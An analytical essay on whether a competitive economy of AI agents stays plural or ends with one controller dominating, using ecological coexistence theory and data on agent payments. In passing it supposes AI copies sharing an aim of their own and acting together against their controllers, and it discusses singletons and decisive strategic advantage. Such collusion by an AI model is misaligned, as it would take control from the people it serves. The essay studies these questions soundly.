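# Will an economy of competing AI agents stay plural, or will one agent win?

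## What it means for one AI agent to win

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over time and holds or spends resources as it does. Businesses and software developers already use agents to write code, book travel and buy data, and some agents have their own budgets. If agents with separate aims become numerous and capable, they will compete for computing power (compute), money, and energy for data centres. Such an economy might keep many independent parties indefinitely, much as economies of firms and households do now, or one party might end up holding nearly everything.

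Whether one AI agent wins depends on technology and economics, but whether an observer reports a winner also depends on what the observer counts. For example, one AI model could run every agent in the world while thousands of rival owners give those agents their orders. That economy is a monopoly if the observer counts models but competitive if the observer counts owners.

### Models, copies and controllers

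Three units are easy to confuse. The model is the trained system, stored as a file of numerical weights. A running copy is one instance of a model at work, with its own instructions and memory. The controller is the person, organisation or AI whose aims one or more agents serve.

Suppose an economy contains 1,000 agents with equal resources, each a single running copy of a model. Of these, 600 are copies of model A, 300 of model B and 100 of model C. Fifty controllers have 20 agents each. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each party's percentage share and adds the squares. It ranges from near 0 for a fragmented market to 10,000 for a monopoly.

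| Unit | Number | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Controllers | 50 | 2% | 200 |
| Models | 3 | 60% | 4,600 |

The same economy looks highly fragmented when measured by copies, competitive by controllers, and close to a duopoly by models (two equal rivals would score 5,000). If model A drives out the other two, the model index rises to 10,000, but there are still fifty controllers with 2% each, and their fifty sets of aims can still conflict. If instead the models stay the same and one controller buys up agents until it has 951, leaving one for each of the other 49, the controller index rises to about 9,045 while the other two rows of the table don't change. Those 951 agents could have many different specialties, so the economy could look diverse to anyone who didn't check who controlled them.

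Copies are the worst unit to count, because they are so easy to create. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe agents that split into several versions, hand out subtasks and then recombine the results. Such an agent might go from one copy to forty in a morning with no change in the goals being pursued. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, noted that giving each program one vote would immediately produce vast numbers of programs with no use except voting.

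Winning depends on whose aims the resources end up serving, so the controller is the right unit for asking who wins, though it is the hardest of the three to observe. Fifty controllers who all rely on model A are independent only as long as its copies do what each controller wants. If the developer of model A could redirect every copy with an update, or if the copies shared an aim of their own and acted on it together, fifty controllers could quickly become one without any change in the agents' recorded owners.

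Payment records already show the problem on a small scale. Many agents pay through x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025 and that lets software buy online services with dollar-pegged tokens. A developer puts tokens into a wallet, and the agent spends them without asking a person to approve each purchase (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). The developer is the controller, and one developer can fund any number of wallets. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines 136.7 million x402 payments made from September 2025 to June 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. The 112 busiest wallets made just over half of the payments. When the paper groups wallets that shared a funder or a telltale pattern in their addresses, three operators account for more than half.

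The addresses that relay these payments looked even more competitive, with 129 of them and a concentration index of only 292. But the nine that ranked fourth to twelfth each carried between 3.24% and 3.26% of the traffic. Independent businesses would be unlikely to have such similar shares, so Ling and colleagues infer that one operator was spreading its traffic evenly across its own addresses. They acknowledge that their grouping of payers is less certain. A custodian that funds wallets for many unrelated customers leaves the same trace as one owner with many wallets, so their count of three controllers may be too low.

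The sums are tiny. The 136.7 million payments came to $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each, and 85% of them went from a wallet to itself or stayed within a linked group of wallets. Ling and colleagues can only narrow the value of independent trade to between $188,000 and $20.3 million. Grigera Naón reports figures from the blockchain analysts Chainalysis showing that the cumulative count had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. But a cumulative count cannot fall, and Adams (2026), in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?*, puts the drop in x402 volume during 2026 at 93%. Card networks are also preparing for agents. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). So in late 2026 there are agents with budgets, but they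 are not competing for a large part of the world's compute, capital and energy.

### Domination, plurality and the singleton

A controller's share is the fraction of all contested resources that it holds. Share and wealth can move in opposite directions. A controller that starts with 2% and grows by 20% a year in an economy growing by 50% a year will have about six times its original wealth after a decade, but its share will have shrunk to about 0.2%. Whether it has survived depends on what it needs its resources for. It is well placed if it only wants to run a fixed set of services, but in trouble if it has to outbid rivals for chips or defend itself against them.

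Domination means that one controller holds nearly all contested resources and no rival can reverse this. Plurality means that several independent controllers persist, whether a handful or millions. In an oligopoly of, say, four controllers, each has to anticipate what the other three will do, so game theory is the natural tool for studying them. In a market of millions, no single controller's move matters much to the rest, and models of prices or evolution fit better. An argument that four large controllers would survive doesn't show that small ones would, and a world without small controllers could still be plural.

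In 1988, Miller and Drexler compared two patterns for an economy of competing programs, the biological ecosystem and the market. The measure of success is control of biomass and free energy in an ecosystem, and net worth in a market. Animals take resources by force, so selection favours what Miller and Drexler call teeth and armour. In their idealised market, the computer system makes theft impossible, and a program can obtain another's resources only by offering something in return. Selection then favours programs that produce well and buy warily. They also proposed a "direct market", in which a successful program keeps its earnings, acquires more processing power and copies itself. Such a program would be its own controller, unlike today's agents, whose developers fund their wallets.

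Miller and Drexler left open whether this market would stay plural. They listed monopoly among its unsolved problems, partly because nobody can recognise a monopoly before deciding what counts as an industry. They doubted that argument alone could settle the question and suggested building such markets without safeguards to see what happened. Their optimism about cooperation also depends on the ban on theft. If a strong enough agent can break or rewrite the rules, the comparison with teeth and armour applies again.

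The standard term for the opposite of a plural outcome is "singleton", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows because its followers reward each other and penalise outsiders. Bostrom stresses that a singleton may contain a great variety of independent agents with goals of their own.

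A singleton is therefore a much broader notion than domination. Fifty controllers with 2% each, living under a world government that none of them can overthrow, form both a plurality and a singleton. Miller and Drexler's idealised market may itself need something like a singleton, because an agency able to make theft permanently impossible everywhere would already have much of the power in Bostrom's definition. Domination creates a singleton or something very close to one, since a controller with nearly everything and no rival able to reverse its position can settle most other matters too.

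Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long rise in the scale of social organisation, from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international institutions. That trend is some evidence for unified decision-making at the top, but much weaker evidence for domination, because nation states mostly left property in the hands of millions of separate owners. His argument about technological breakthroughs is more relevant to domination, since an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he called a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".

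The economist Robin Hanson has done more than most to work out what a world without a single winner might look like. Bostrom cites a 1998 model of Hanson's in which rival colonists, with no singleton to restrain them, use up shared resources as they race into space. Hanson later described an economy of emulated human minds that copy themselves and compete for work. Neither scenario sounds especially comfortable, and a world can stay plural while most of its members gain little from it.

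Evans and colleagues are more optimistic. They think advanced AI will be "plural, social" and that the idea of a single enormous mind is almost certainly wrong. Part of their evidence is that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 do better on hard problems by simulating a debate among several perspectives. But this is evidence about how AI reasons, and one controller could still own all the perspectives in the debate. Evans and colleagues also propose separate institutions with AI systems that check one another, to keep power divided, but the finding about reasoning is no reason to expect anyone to adopt this.

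### What would count as stable

Suppose four controllers hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the contested resources. If there are still four of them ten years later, the number of controllers has persisted, even if the largest and smallest have changed places. If each also holds roughly what it held before, their shares have persisted. If a fire destroys half the data centres of the 20% controller, which then climbs back to 20%, the system has returned after a shock. An economy can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, shares may stay the same for years only because nothing disturbs them, then change permanently after the first serious shock.

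Ecologists have had trouble defining stability for decades. Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, recommend asking which stability property holds in which ecological situation, and they distrust general statements that don't specify both. The review *Stability in plant–pollinator communities across organizational levels* distinguishes at least four properties. For AI agents, persistence corresponds roughly to the number of controllers, temporal invariability to the steadiness of their shares, and resilience to recovery after a shock. Resistance is the ability to come through a shock unchanged. *Resistance and Resilience of Species Composition* points out that, for meadows, the period of observation also matters. Similarly, controllers' shares that look settled from month to month may be drifting steadily towards one controller over ten years.

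Even with these senses kept apart, "one winner or many" leaves out some possibilities. Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines its subject as any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, which includes much more than peaceful coexistence. For example, a different controller could hold 90% of everything each year. Any single year would look like domination, but no controller would keep its position, so by definition none would dominate. This should reassure anyone worried about permanent rule by one party, even though a controller would lose nearly everything each year.

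Another possibility is general collapse. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs set off a sudden, severe fall in the stock market. If agents trade faster than people can react and their markets connect closely to the human economy, a similar crash could spread well beyond the agents. Total resources need to be tracked as well as shares, because if every controller loses nine tenths of its resources, every share stays the same.

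Stable coexistence is a stricter condition than plurality, because it requires that each competitor recover after becoming rare. Ecologists test for this with the invasion growth rate, which *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* defines as a species' average growth rate per individual when it is relatively rare and the rest of the community is at a steady state. A species with a positive rate recovers from low numbers, at least in the short term, while one with a negative rate declines to extinction under current conditions. In a growing AI economy, a positive rate is not enough. A controller whose share has fallen to 1% must grow faster in percentage terms than the incumbents, or its share will keep shrinking. The test also covers only the case where a single competitor is in difficulty. *Estimates of microbial community stability using relative invader growth rates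 are robust* notes that natural disturbances usually hit several species at once, and a chip shortage or a market crash would do the same to controllers. A small controller that depends on other small ones as customers or allies might recover easily from a setback of its own but not from one that hits them all.

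## When two rivals for one resource can coexist

Whether a competitor can recover from rarity is easiest to work out for two species living on the same food. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra published equations for such a contest about a century ago, and ecologists still start from them. For species 1,

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − a₁₁N₁ − a₁₂N₂)

The equation for species 2 is the same with the labels swapped. N₁ and N₂ are the abundances of the two species, and dN₁/dt is how fast N₁ is changing. r₁ is the growth rate per individual of species 1 in an empty habitat, and the bracket is the fraction of that rate that remains after crowding. Crowding by its own species subtracts a₁₁N₁, which is self-limitation, and crowding by the rival subtracts a₁₂N₂. So a₁₂ measures how much one unit of species 2 slows the growth of species 1. For AI agents, N₁ can stand for the resources a controller holds, and r₁ for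 how fast it would grow if chips, energy and customers were plentiful.

Suppose species 1 has the habitat to itself. It grows until its bracket reaches zero, at N₁ = 1/a₁₁. If a few individuals of species 2 then arrive, too few to affect anything, they grow at the rate r₂(1 − a₂₁/a₁₁), which is positive only if a₂₁ is smaller than a₁₁. Likewise, if species 2 is there first, species 1 can invade only if a₁₂ is smaller than a₂₂. If both conditions hold, the species coexist, because each slows its own growth more than it slows its rival's. If only one species can invade, it eliminates the other, which is called competitive exclusion. If neither can invade, the one with a big enough head start wins.

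If a₁₁ = a₂₂ = 1, a₁₂ = 0.5 and a₂₁ = 0.8, species 1 grows at 50% of its maximum rate when rare and species 2 at 20%, so both recover. Setting both brackets to zero gives N₁ ≈ 0.83 and N₂ ≈ 0.33. If a₂₁ is 1.1 instead, species 2 shrinks at a tenth of r₂ when species 1 is at full strength, and it eventually dies out. The decline can be slow. If r₂ is 100% a year, species 2 takes about seven years to halve.

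The switch from coexistence to exclusion comes at a₂₁ = 1, but species 2 becomes scarce before that. Its share of the combined total is 29% when a₂₁ is 0.8, 9% when it is 0.95 and 2% when it is 0.99. So two controllers could pass the test for stable coexistence while one of them held 98% of the combined total.

### Gause's experiments

The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause tested these ideas on *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), he describes putting 20 *P. aurelia* and 20 *P. caudatum* together in small tubes and replacing the liquid and bacteria every day to keep the food supply constant. In the series with the least food, *P. aurelia* levelled off at a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64 when each was grown alone. When grown together, they were eating all the food by the fifth day, with *P. aurelia* at about 65 and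 *P. caudatum* at about 25. *P. caudatum* then gradually died out.

This result depended on how fast each species replaced its losses, as well as on how much it ate. Gause calculated that a unit of *P. caudatum* eats as much as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*. With that figure in the equations, any mixture of the two that eats all the food should stay as it is. But every day he removed a tenth of the liquid to count the animals, then destroyed the sample. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so after each removal it regained its losses and took some of its rival's food. AI controllers would face a similar steady loss as their chips wore out or became obsolete. Among otherwise equal rivals, the one that rebuilt fastest would gain share.

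The bacterium in these tubes favored *P. aurelia* by producing waste that held *P. caudatum* back. In later work without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better, so the likely winner depended on whether food or waste limited growth more.

The coexisting pair comes from experiments that Gause published in 1935. Gause explains in *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936) that *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria* lived together on a mixed diet. *P. aurelia* fed more on bacteria suspended near the top of the tube and *P. bursaria* on yeast that settled at the bottom, though both could live anywhere in the tube. The mixture returned to stable proportions after most disturbances, but not all, because *P. aurelia* was sensitive to its rival's waste. *P. caudatum*, which lost the earlier contest, also survived alongside *P. bursaria*, according to Macmillan's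 *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources*.

Dividing up the food may not fully explain their coexistence. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* points out that *P. bursaria* carries green algae inside it, which may supply it with sugars and with chemicals that harm competitors. In *gauseR*, Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020) closely fitted the equations to Gause's data on *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum*, which did not coexist, but they couldn't reproduce the irregular cycles of a well-known experiment with predatory mites.

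Outside the laboratory, finding two species in the same area is weak evidence that they can coexist. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* describes two plants that grow in the same remnants of oak savanna, even though one excludes the other within a patch. Similarly, a market with many AI agents today may not yet have eliminated the weaker ones.

### Overlap and competitive ability

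The ecologist Peter Chesson rewrote the test to separate how similar two rivals are from how good they are. For Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* (2011), coexistence requires

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

Here ρ is niche overlap, which runs from 0 when the rivals share no resources to 1 when they use resources in identical proportions. The ratio κ₁/κ₂ compares their average competitive ability. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, write both in terms of the Lotka–Volterra coefficients, as ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁/(a₁₁a₂₂)) and κ₁/κ₂ = √(a₂₁a₂₂/(a₁₂a₁₁)). Substituting these into Chesson's condition gives a₁₂ < a₂₂ and a₂₁ < a₁₁, so the two tests are equivalent.

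| | a₂₁ = 0.8 | a₂₁ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Niche overlap, ρ | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Ability ratio, κ₁/κ₂ | 1.26 | 1.48 |
| Upper limit, 1/ρ | 1.58 | 1.35 |
| Outcome | Coexistence | Species 2 dies out |

The more two rivals overlap, the more evenly matched they must be to coexist. At an overlap of two thirds, one species has to be more than 1.5 times as able as the other to exclude it. At 0.95, an advantage of just over 5% is enough. At 1, any advantage is enough, and even two perfectly matched species don't coexist stably, because neither tends to recover when it becomes rare. Their numbers drift at random until one is gone. Chance can also end coexistence that is stable in the equations. *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion* (Badali and Zilman, 2020) studies how this risk depends on overlap in finite populations.

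Handicapping the stronger rival therefore helps the two coexist only if they differ in what they use. Chesson gives the example of a predator that mostly kills the dominant species. The dominant species then needs more food to make up its losses, so its κ falls towards those of its competitors. But if the species use exactly the same resources, no handicap gives the weaker one a way to recover when rare.

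For AI agents, a resource in this sense is something that becomes scarcer for others when one agent uses it, and that slows their growth when it is scarce. Chips, electricity and paying customers are resources, but a published training method isn't, because any number of agents can use it at once.

Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, explain how to calculate overlap from what each agent uses, in a model by the ecologist Robert MacArthur. The effect of one competitor on the other is the product of their consumption rates for each resource, added up over all resources. Resources count for more if they are valuable or abundant, and for less if they renew quickly. Suppose controller A serves three customers in France for every one in Japan, controller B does the reverse, and the two markets carry equal weight. A's self-limitation is 3×3 + 1×1 = 10,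 and so is B's. The effect of each on the other is 3×1 + 1×3 = 6. The overlap is 6/10, or 0.6, so A could be up to 1.67 times as able as B without driving it out. If both served the two countries equally, the overlap would be 1.

Self-limitation is harder to find in the market for chips. If A and B rent the same chips at the same price, every chip that A takes raises the price equally for both. A's growth then hurts B as much as it hurts A, so the shared price doesn't protect B. A limit that falls mainly on A as it grows would protect B. For example, A might run out of the customers it serves best, or customers might refuse to depend on a single supplier.

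### Tilman's rule for one limiting resource

The Lotka–Volterra coefficients describe how much competitors harm each other without explaining why. In the 1970s the ecologist David Tilman developed a theory that starts from the resource. Each species has a break-even level of the resource, called R* (R-star), at which its growth balances its losses. If a single resource limits every species, the one with the lowest R* should eliminate the rest. That species keeps growing and using up the resource until the resource falls to the species' R*, where all its competitors decline.

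Invasion experiments with two freshwater algae fit the rule. When silicate was scarce, *Fragilaria*, which needs less of it, could invade established cultures of *Tabellaria*, but *Tabellaria* couldn't invade cultures of *Fragilaria*. The result was the same when phosphate was scarce, although measurements had found no difference in how much phosphate the two need. So an advantage too small to measure may be enough to decide the winner.

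In an AI economy, scarcity raises the price of a resource. Suppose the supply of chips is fixed. Agent A can pay up to $3 an hour for a chip and still cover its costs, while agent B can pay only $2. At a rent of $1 both expand, and their demand pushes the rent up. Above $2, B shrinks, but A keeps expanding until the rent reaches $3. B loses even if it grew twice as fast as A when chips were cheap. The agent that earns the most from each hour on a chip has the highest break-even rent, which is the equivalent here of having the lowest R*.

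### Why coexistence needs trade-offs

Ecologists use the term "Darwinian demon" for an imaginary organism that is best at everything, such as one that breeds early and often, lives forever and needs less of every resource than its rivals. Suppose a demon grows faster than a rival under all conditions. When the demon has filled the habitat, its growth rate is zero, so the rival's must be below zero. The rival also declines if conditions fluctuate, because the demon's growth rate averages zero over time and the rival's is lower at every moment. More kinds of resources, seasons or habitats wouldn't save the rival, because it has no advantage in any of them.

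Competitors can coexist only if each is better at something. No real organism is best at everything, partly because food that goes into seeds or eggs can't also go into roots or muscles. AI models face trade-offs too. A larger model usually costs more to run, and computing time spent training for one task is not available for another. But a controller that owns many models could escape a trade-off that no single model can, by running a cheap model for simple requests and an expensive one for hard requests. To come close to being best at everything, a controller needs only the best model of each kind and enough money to run them all.

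### Ways round exclusion

The most obvious way for rivals to coexist is to have more than one limiting resource. Cui and colleagues explain that, at a steady state, there can generally be no more species than resources. Two resources allow two species to coexist, but don't guarantee it. Each species must be able to survive on less of one resource than its rival needs, and the supply must not be too skewed toward either resource. Each must also use relatively more of the resource that matters more to its own growth.

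Suppose controller A is mainly short of chips and controller B is mainly short of electricity. If A also uses relatively more chips and B relatively more electricity, each one's expansion limits its own growth more than its rival's, and they can coexist. If instead A uses relatively more electricity and B relatively more chips, each one's expansion limits its rival's growth more than its own, and the one that starts out larger can win. If new power stations made electricity plentiful, only chips would be scarce, and the R* rule would apply again.

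Lakes appear to break the limit on the number of species. As Tilman recounts, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson noted in 1961 that most lakes contain many times more species of algae than limiting nutrients, a puzzle known as the paradox of the plankton. One explanation is that the limit applies to a steady state, which lakes seldom reach. If the seasons change before the best competitor in each season has eliminated the others, the advantage can keep moving between species.

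But change alone isn't enough, since each species must still be able to recover when it becomes rare. Chesson describes a "lottery" model in which species can coexist stably only because the environment varies. Each species has good periods in which it can grow from low numbers, and it keeps enough of those gains through the bad periods. Similarly, some AI agents might be profitable only when electricity is cheap. They would need cash reserves or long contracts to last until prices fell again.

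Competitors can even create the fluctuations themselves, as Robert Armstrong and Richard McGehee had shown by 1980. Suppose one consumer's intake levels off when food is plentiful, following the formula R/(1 + R) for a food level R. Its feeding makes the food supply swing between 1 and 9 units, spending equal time at each. The average is 5, but because its intake levels off, the consumer does only as well as it would on a steady 2.3 units. A rival whose growth rises in direct proportion to food, and which breaks even at 4 units, would starve on a steady 2.3 but can grow when the average is 5. If the rival took over, it would hold the food steady at 4, which is enough for the first consumer to grow again. In the model, then, two species can persist on one resource. An agent that can use any amount of spare computing time might similarly survive on what a steadier rival leaves unused in slack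 hours.

Space can also help rivals coexist, because organisms compete mostly with their neighbours. According to *Consequences of spatial patterns for coexistence in species-rich plant communities* (2021), a plant species is more likely to invade if the way its plants are spaced weakens competition with other species relative to competition among its own members. In *Axiomatic-deductive theory of competition of complete competitors* (2020), Kalmykov and Kalmykov simulated two species that needed exactly the same sites on a grid. When each species started from one individual, the two coexisted despite differences of up to 31% in their ability to win a contested site. When half the grid was occupied at the start, the limit was 22%. Larger differences led to exclusion. The model is very idealised.

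Distance protects AI agents from competitors much less than it protects plants, because software can reach customers on another continent almost instantly. But data centres and power lines are fixed in place, and national laws can keep foreign competitors out. If a controller's sites are concentrated in one region, its expansion mainly raises its own costs there, so it limits its own growth more than its rivals', as coexistence requires.

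### Copying, retraining and trade

The equations treat each competitor's abilities as fixed. *P. caudatum* couldn't study *P. aurelia* and adopt its way of feeding, but the owner of a losing AI agent can copy the winner's methods. This makes the two agents more alike both in ability and in the resources they use. Suppose A is 1.26 times as able as B and their overlap is 0.63, so that they coexist. B then copies most of what A does, which cuts A's advantage to 1.05 but raises the overlap to 0.97. Coexistence now requires an advantage below 1.03, so B dies out despite having become a better competitor. Song and colleagues find that overlap and ability are almost always entangled when both arise from the use of real resources, and that a change that seems to favour coexistence can prevent it. B could still survive by copying every new improvement before A's lead did much damage.

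An agent's developer can also retrain it to serve different customers or use different hardware. Evolution changes species' niches too, but over generations, whereas retraining could finish long before a slowly shrinking agent runs out of money. An agent that fails the test today may therefore survive if it can find customers that nobody serves well. But A's developer can retrain A too, and may follow B into any market that turns out to be profitable.

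Trade, which has no counterpart in Gause's tubes, could work for or against plurality. An alga can't swap spare silicate for phosphate, but a controller with spare electricity can sell it and buy chips. The more easily resources can be exchanged, the more they act like a single resource, money, and the less controllers are protected by needing different things. But trade can also make a rival useful. Mühlbauer and colleagues describe a version of the equations in which negative coefficients mean harm and two positive ones mean that the species benefit each other. Gause counted such mutual help as a second route to a stable mixture.

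Trade also lets a controller survive the failure of its agent. Suppose B owns 1,000 chips, and its agent can afford only $2 an hour for each, while A's agent can afford $3. B could shut its agent down and rent the chips to A for between $2 and $3 an hour. A's agent would then have eliminated B's, but B would still own its chips and would earn more from them than before. Whether B kept its share of the economy would depend on how A and B split the extra dollar, and on A being unable to take the chips without paying.

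## What happens in communities of many species over time

An economy of AI agents could have thousands of competitors, and their developers would keep improving them. The tests for two rivals aren't enough to predict the outcome, because a change in one competitor can affect many others, whose responses then affect the first. Ecologists have studied this problem with equations for large communities and with bacteria that evolve within days.

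### May's limit on complexity

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May argued that a community becomes less stable as it gains species and connections. According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), he meant this as something of a polemic against the idea that complexity makes ecosystems stable.

May started with a community in which every species holds steady, and asked whether it returns to that state after a small disturbance. Let xᵢ be how far species i is from its steady abundance. Then

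dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼxⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other species j. The term −xᵢ is self-limitation. On its own, each species would return to its steady abundance at a rate of 1, which sets the unit of time. Jᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on the growth of species i. Nobody could measure all these effects in a real community, so May drew them at random. Three numbers then describe the whole community:

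- S is the number of species.
- C, the connectance, is the probability that one species directly affects another.
- σ is the typical strength of the effects that do exist (their standard deviation). They are as likely to help as to harm.

Each species feels direct effects from about SC others. Because the effects have random signs, they partly cancel, and their combined strength grows only as the square root of their number, to about σ√(SC). The community is stable if self-limitation, which has strength 1, outweighs this:

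σ√(SC) < 1

The full derivation treats a disturbance as a mixture of S patterns, each of which grows or fades at a rate set by an eigenvalue of the matrix of effects. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that in a large random community, the eigenvalues lie in a disk of radius σ√(SC). With self-limitation of 1, the disk's centre is at −1, so its right-hand edge is at −1 + σ√(SC). If that edge is below zero, every pattern fades; if it is above zero, at least one grows, and the community moves away from its steady state.

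Suppose a community has 100 species, each affecting a tenth of the others, and σ is 0.25. Then σ√(SC) is 0.25 × √10, or 0.79, and the community is stable. Above 160 species it becomes unstable. With 200 species, for example, σ√(SC) is 1.12.

A community over the limit won't necessarily end up with one winner, because May's criterion only rules out the original steady state. The community might lose a few species and settle down, or keep all of them while their numbers fluctuate.

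### Why real communities can exceed the limit

Cui and colleagues stress how many assumptions the derivation needs. Real communities don't have random effects, and the kind of interaction matters a great deal. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) lists separate criteria for several kinds. With the same C of 0.1 and σ of 0.25, they give very different limits:

| Interaction between pairs | Approximate limit on species |
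|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 1,210 |
| Random | 160 |
| Competition | 60 |
| Mutual benefit | 50 |

Predators and prey dampen changes in each other's numbers. If the prey multiply, so do the predators, which then eat the prey back down. Competitors amplify changes, because a gain for one weakens the other and gives the first more room to grow. Partners that help each other also amplify changes. An AI economy has plenty of competition, and trade usually benefits both sides, so by this reasoning it may be less stable than a community of the same size with random interactions.

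The pattern of connections can offset this. If every species interacts with ten others however large the community is, C falls as S rises and SC stays at 10, so the number of species makes no difference to the random criterion. AI controllers that each had a few regular suppliers and rivals would be in a similar position. If they all bid for the same chips, C would be 1, and with random effects and a σ of 0.25 the limit would be only 16 controllers. But a small controller in a large market hardly moves the price of chips, so σ would probably be much lower. The danger would come from controllers big enough to move prices for everyone.

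May ended by urging ecologists to look for the "devious strategies" that keep natural systems stable. One likely reason for this stability is that communities that exist today have already lost many of the species that didn't fit.

### Three phases in bacterial cultures

Fifty years after May's paper, Hu, Amor and colleagues, in *Emergent phases of ecological diversity and dynamics mapped in microcosms* (2022), varied both the number of species and the strength of their interactions. They built communities of 2 to 48 species from a library of 48 types of bacteria. They strengthened the interactions by adding food, which let populations grow larger and change their surroundings more, for example by making the liquid more acidic (MIT News, *What drives ecosystems to instability?*).

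In Hu and colleagues' experiments, communities with few species or weak interactions kept all their species and reached a steady state. With more species or stronger interactions, some species died out and the rest reached a steady state. When both were increased further, the abundances kept fluctuating. Aparicio and Liu (2023) point out in *Distinct dynamic phases observed in bacterial microcosms* that communities generally lose species before they lose stability. A shrinking number of AI controllers could therefore be an early sign of instability in an economy that otherwise looks calm.

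Fluctuating communities tended to keep a larger fraction of their species than stable ones did. This fits the idea that changing conditions can stop any one competitor from eliminating the others. Fluctuations don't require many species. In *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations*, the populations of just two types of *E. coli* swung chaotically when food came and went.

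A later experiment by the same group gives one reason to be cautious about interpreting survival in such cultures. In *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) started 17 communities with 20 species each, and between two and nine species survived the first six days. But the researchers added more cells of all 20 species every day to imitate migration in nature, so a species that had almost disappeared always had another chance. A bankrupt AI controller would have no similar supply of fresh capital. New firms might replace it, which would maintain the number of controllers but not save any particular one.

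### What evolution does to a single winner

One might expect evolution to reduce diversity further, since the fastest-growing mutant should replace everything else. Biologists have tested this by starting with a single type and letting it evolve.

In an experiment at the University of Oxford, published in 1998, two biologists grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a common bacterium, in small vessels of broth. Every population started from the same "smooth" type. In vessels left still, the bacteria diversified within three days, and three types dominated: the smooth ancestor, a "wrinkly spreader" that formed a mat on the surface, and a "fuzzy spreader". The biologists shook other vessels to mix the broth and remove the differences between top and bottom, and they found no new types in these.

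The mat gave the wrinkly spreaders better access to oxygen, but as they became common, it grew too heavy to support itself and sank, which limited their growth. The biologists also tested each type as a rare invader of each of the others, starting at about 1 cell to 100. The rare type increased its share in five of the six combinations. The exception was the fuzzy spreader, which could not invade the wrinkly spreader and seemed to persist because of the balance between the other two types.

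The biologists then took ten populations that had already diversified and divided each between a still vessel and a shaken one. Over the next two weeks, the still populations stayed diverse, while the shaken ones quickly lost diversity. Their diversity returned when the biologists stopped shaking them. Merging separate markets for AI agents, through a common technical standard or the end of a national restriction, for example, might reduce diversity as shaking did.

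Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli*, which began in 1988, is a harder test because its flasks are well mixed and contain little food besides a small amount of glucose. Each day, researchers move 1% of each of the 12 populations to fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Most populations have reached 80,000 generations, according to barricklab's *80,000 Generations*.

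One population split into a type that forms large colonies (L) and a type that forms small ones (S). L grows faster on glucose but excretes acetate, which S is better at using after the glucose runs out. Plentiful acetate helps S recover when L is common, and L has more glucose to itself when S is common. Each type therefore gains when it is rare, which is necessary for stable coexistence.

The L and S types coexisted for more than 14,000 generations without any third strain replacing both, according to *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*. Huang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs*, attribute this to two constraints on the cell. Fast growth forces it to excrete acetate, because the alternative way of getting energy takes more protein. Fast growth also makes it slower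 to switch to acetate later. A strain that was best at both growing fast and switching to acetate would beat the pair, but the chemistry of the cell seems to rule it out. Huang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the S type, grown alone, soon evolved a new type resembling L. The new type lost when it had to compete in a culture of the original pair.

Sequencing showed long-term coexistence in most of the 12 populations, and in some it lasted for over 10,000 generations.

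Evolution doesn't always divide a winner into several types, though. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* tracked the DNA of 90 yeast populations and found no stably coexisting lineages. Mutants rose to high numbers, then vanished when fitter ones arrived. In *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut*, *E. coli* that colonised mice formed new types that lasted more than 6,000 generations in some animals, but went through repeated takeovers in others. So a winner can divide, but only if the environment offers different ways to survive and reproduce and no single type can use them all well.

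### Living on another's waste

The L and S types are an example of cross-feeding, in which one organism lives on what another excretes. Cross-feeding weakens the rule that a community can have no more species than resources, because the organisms make new resources as they grow.

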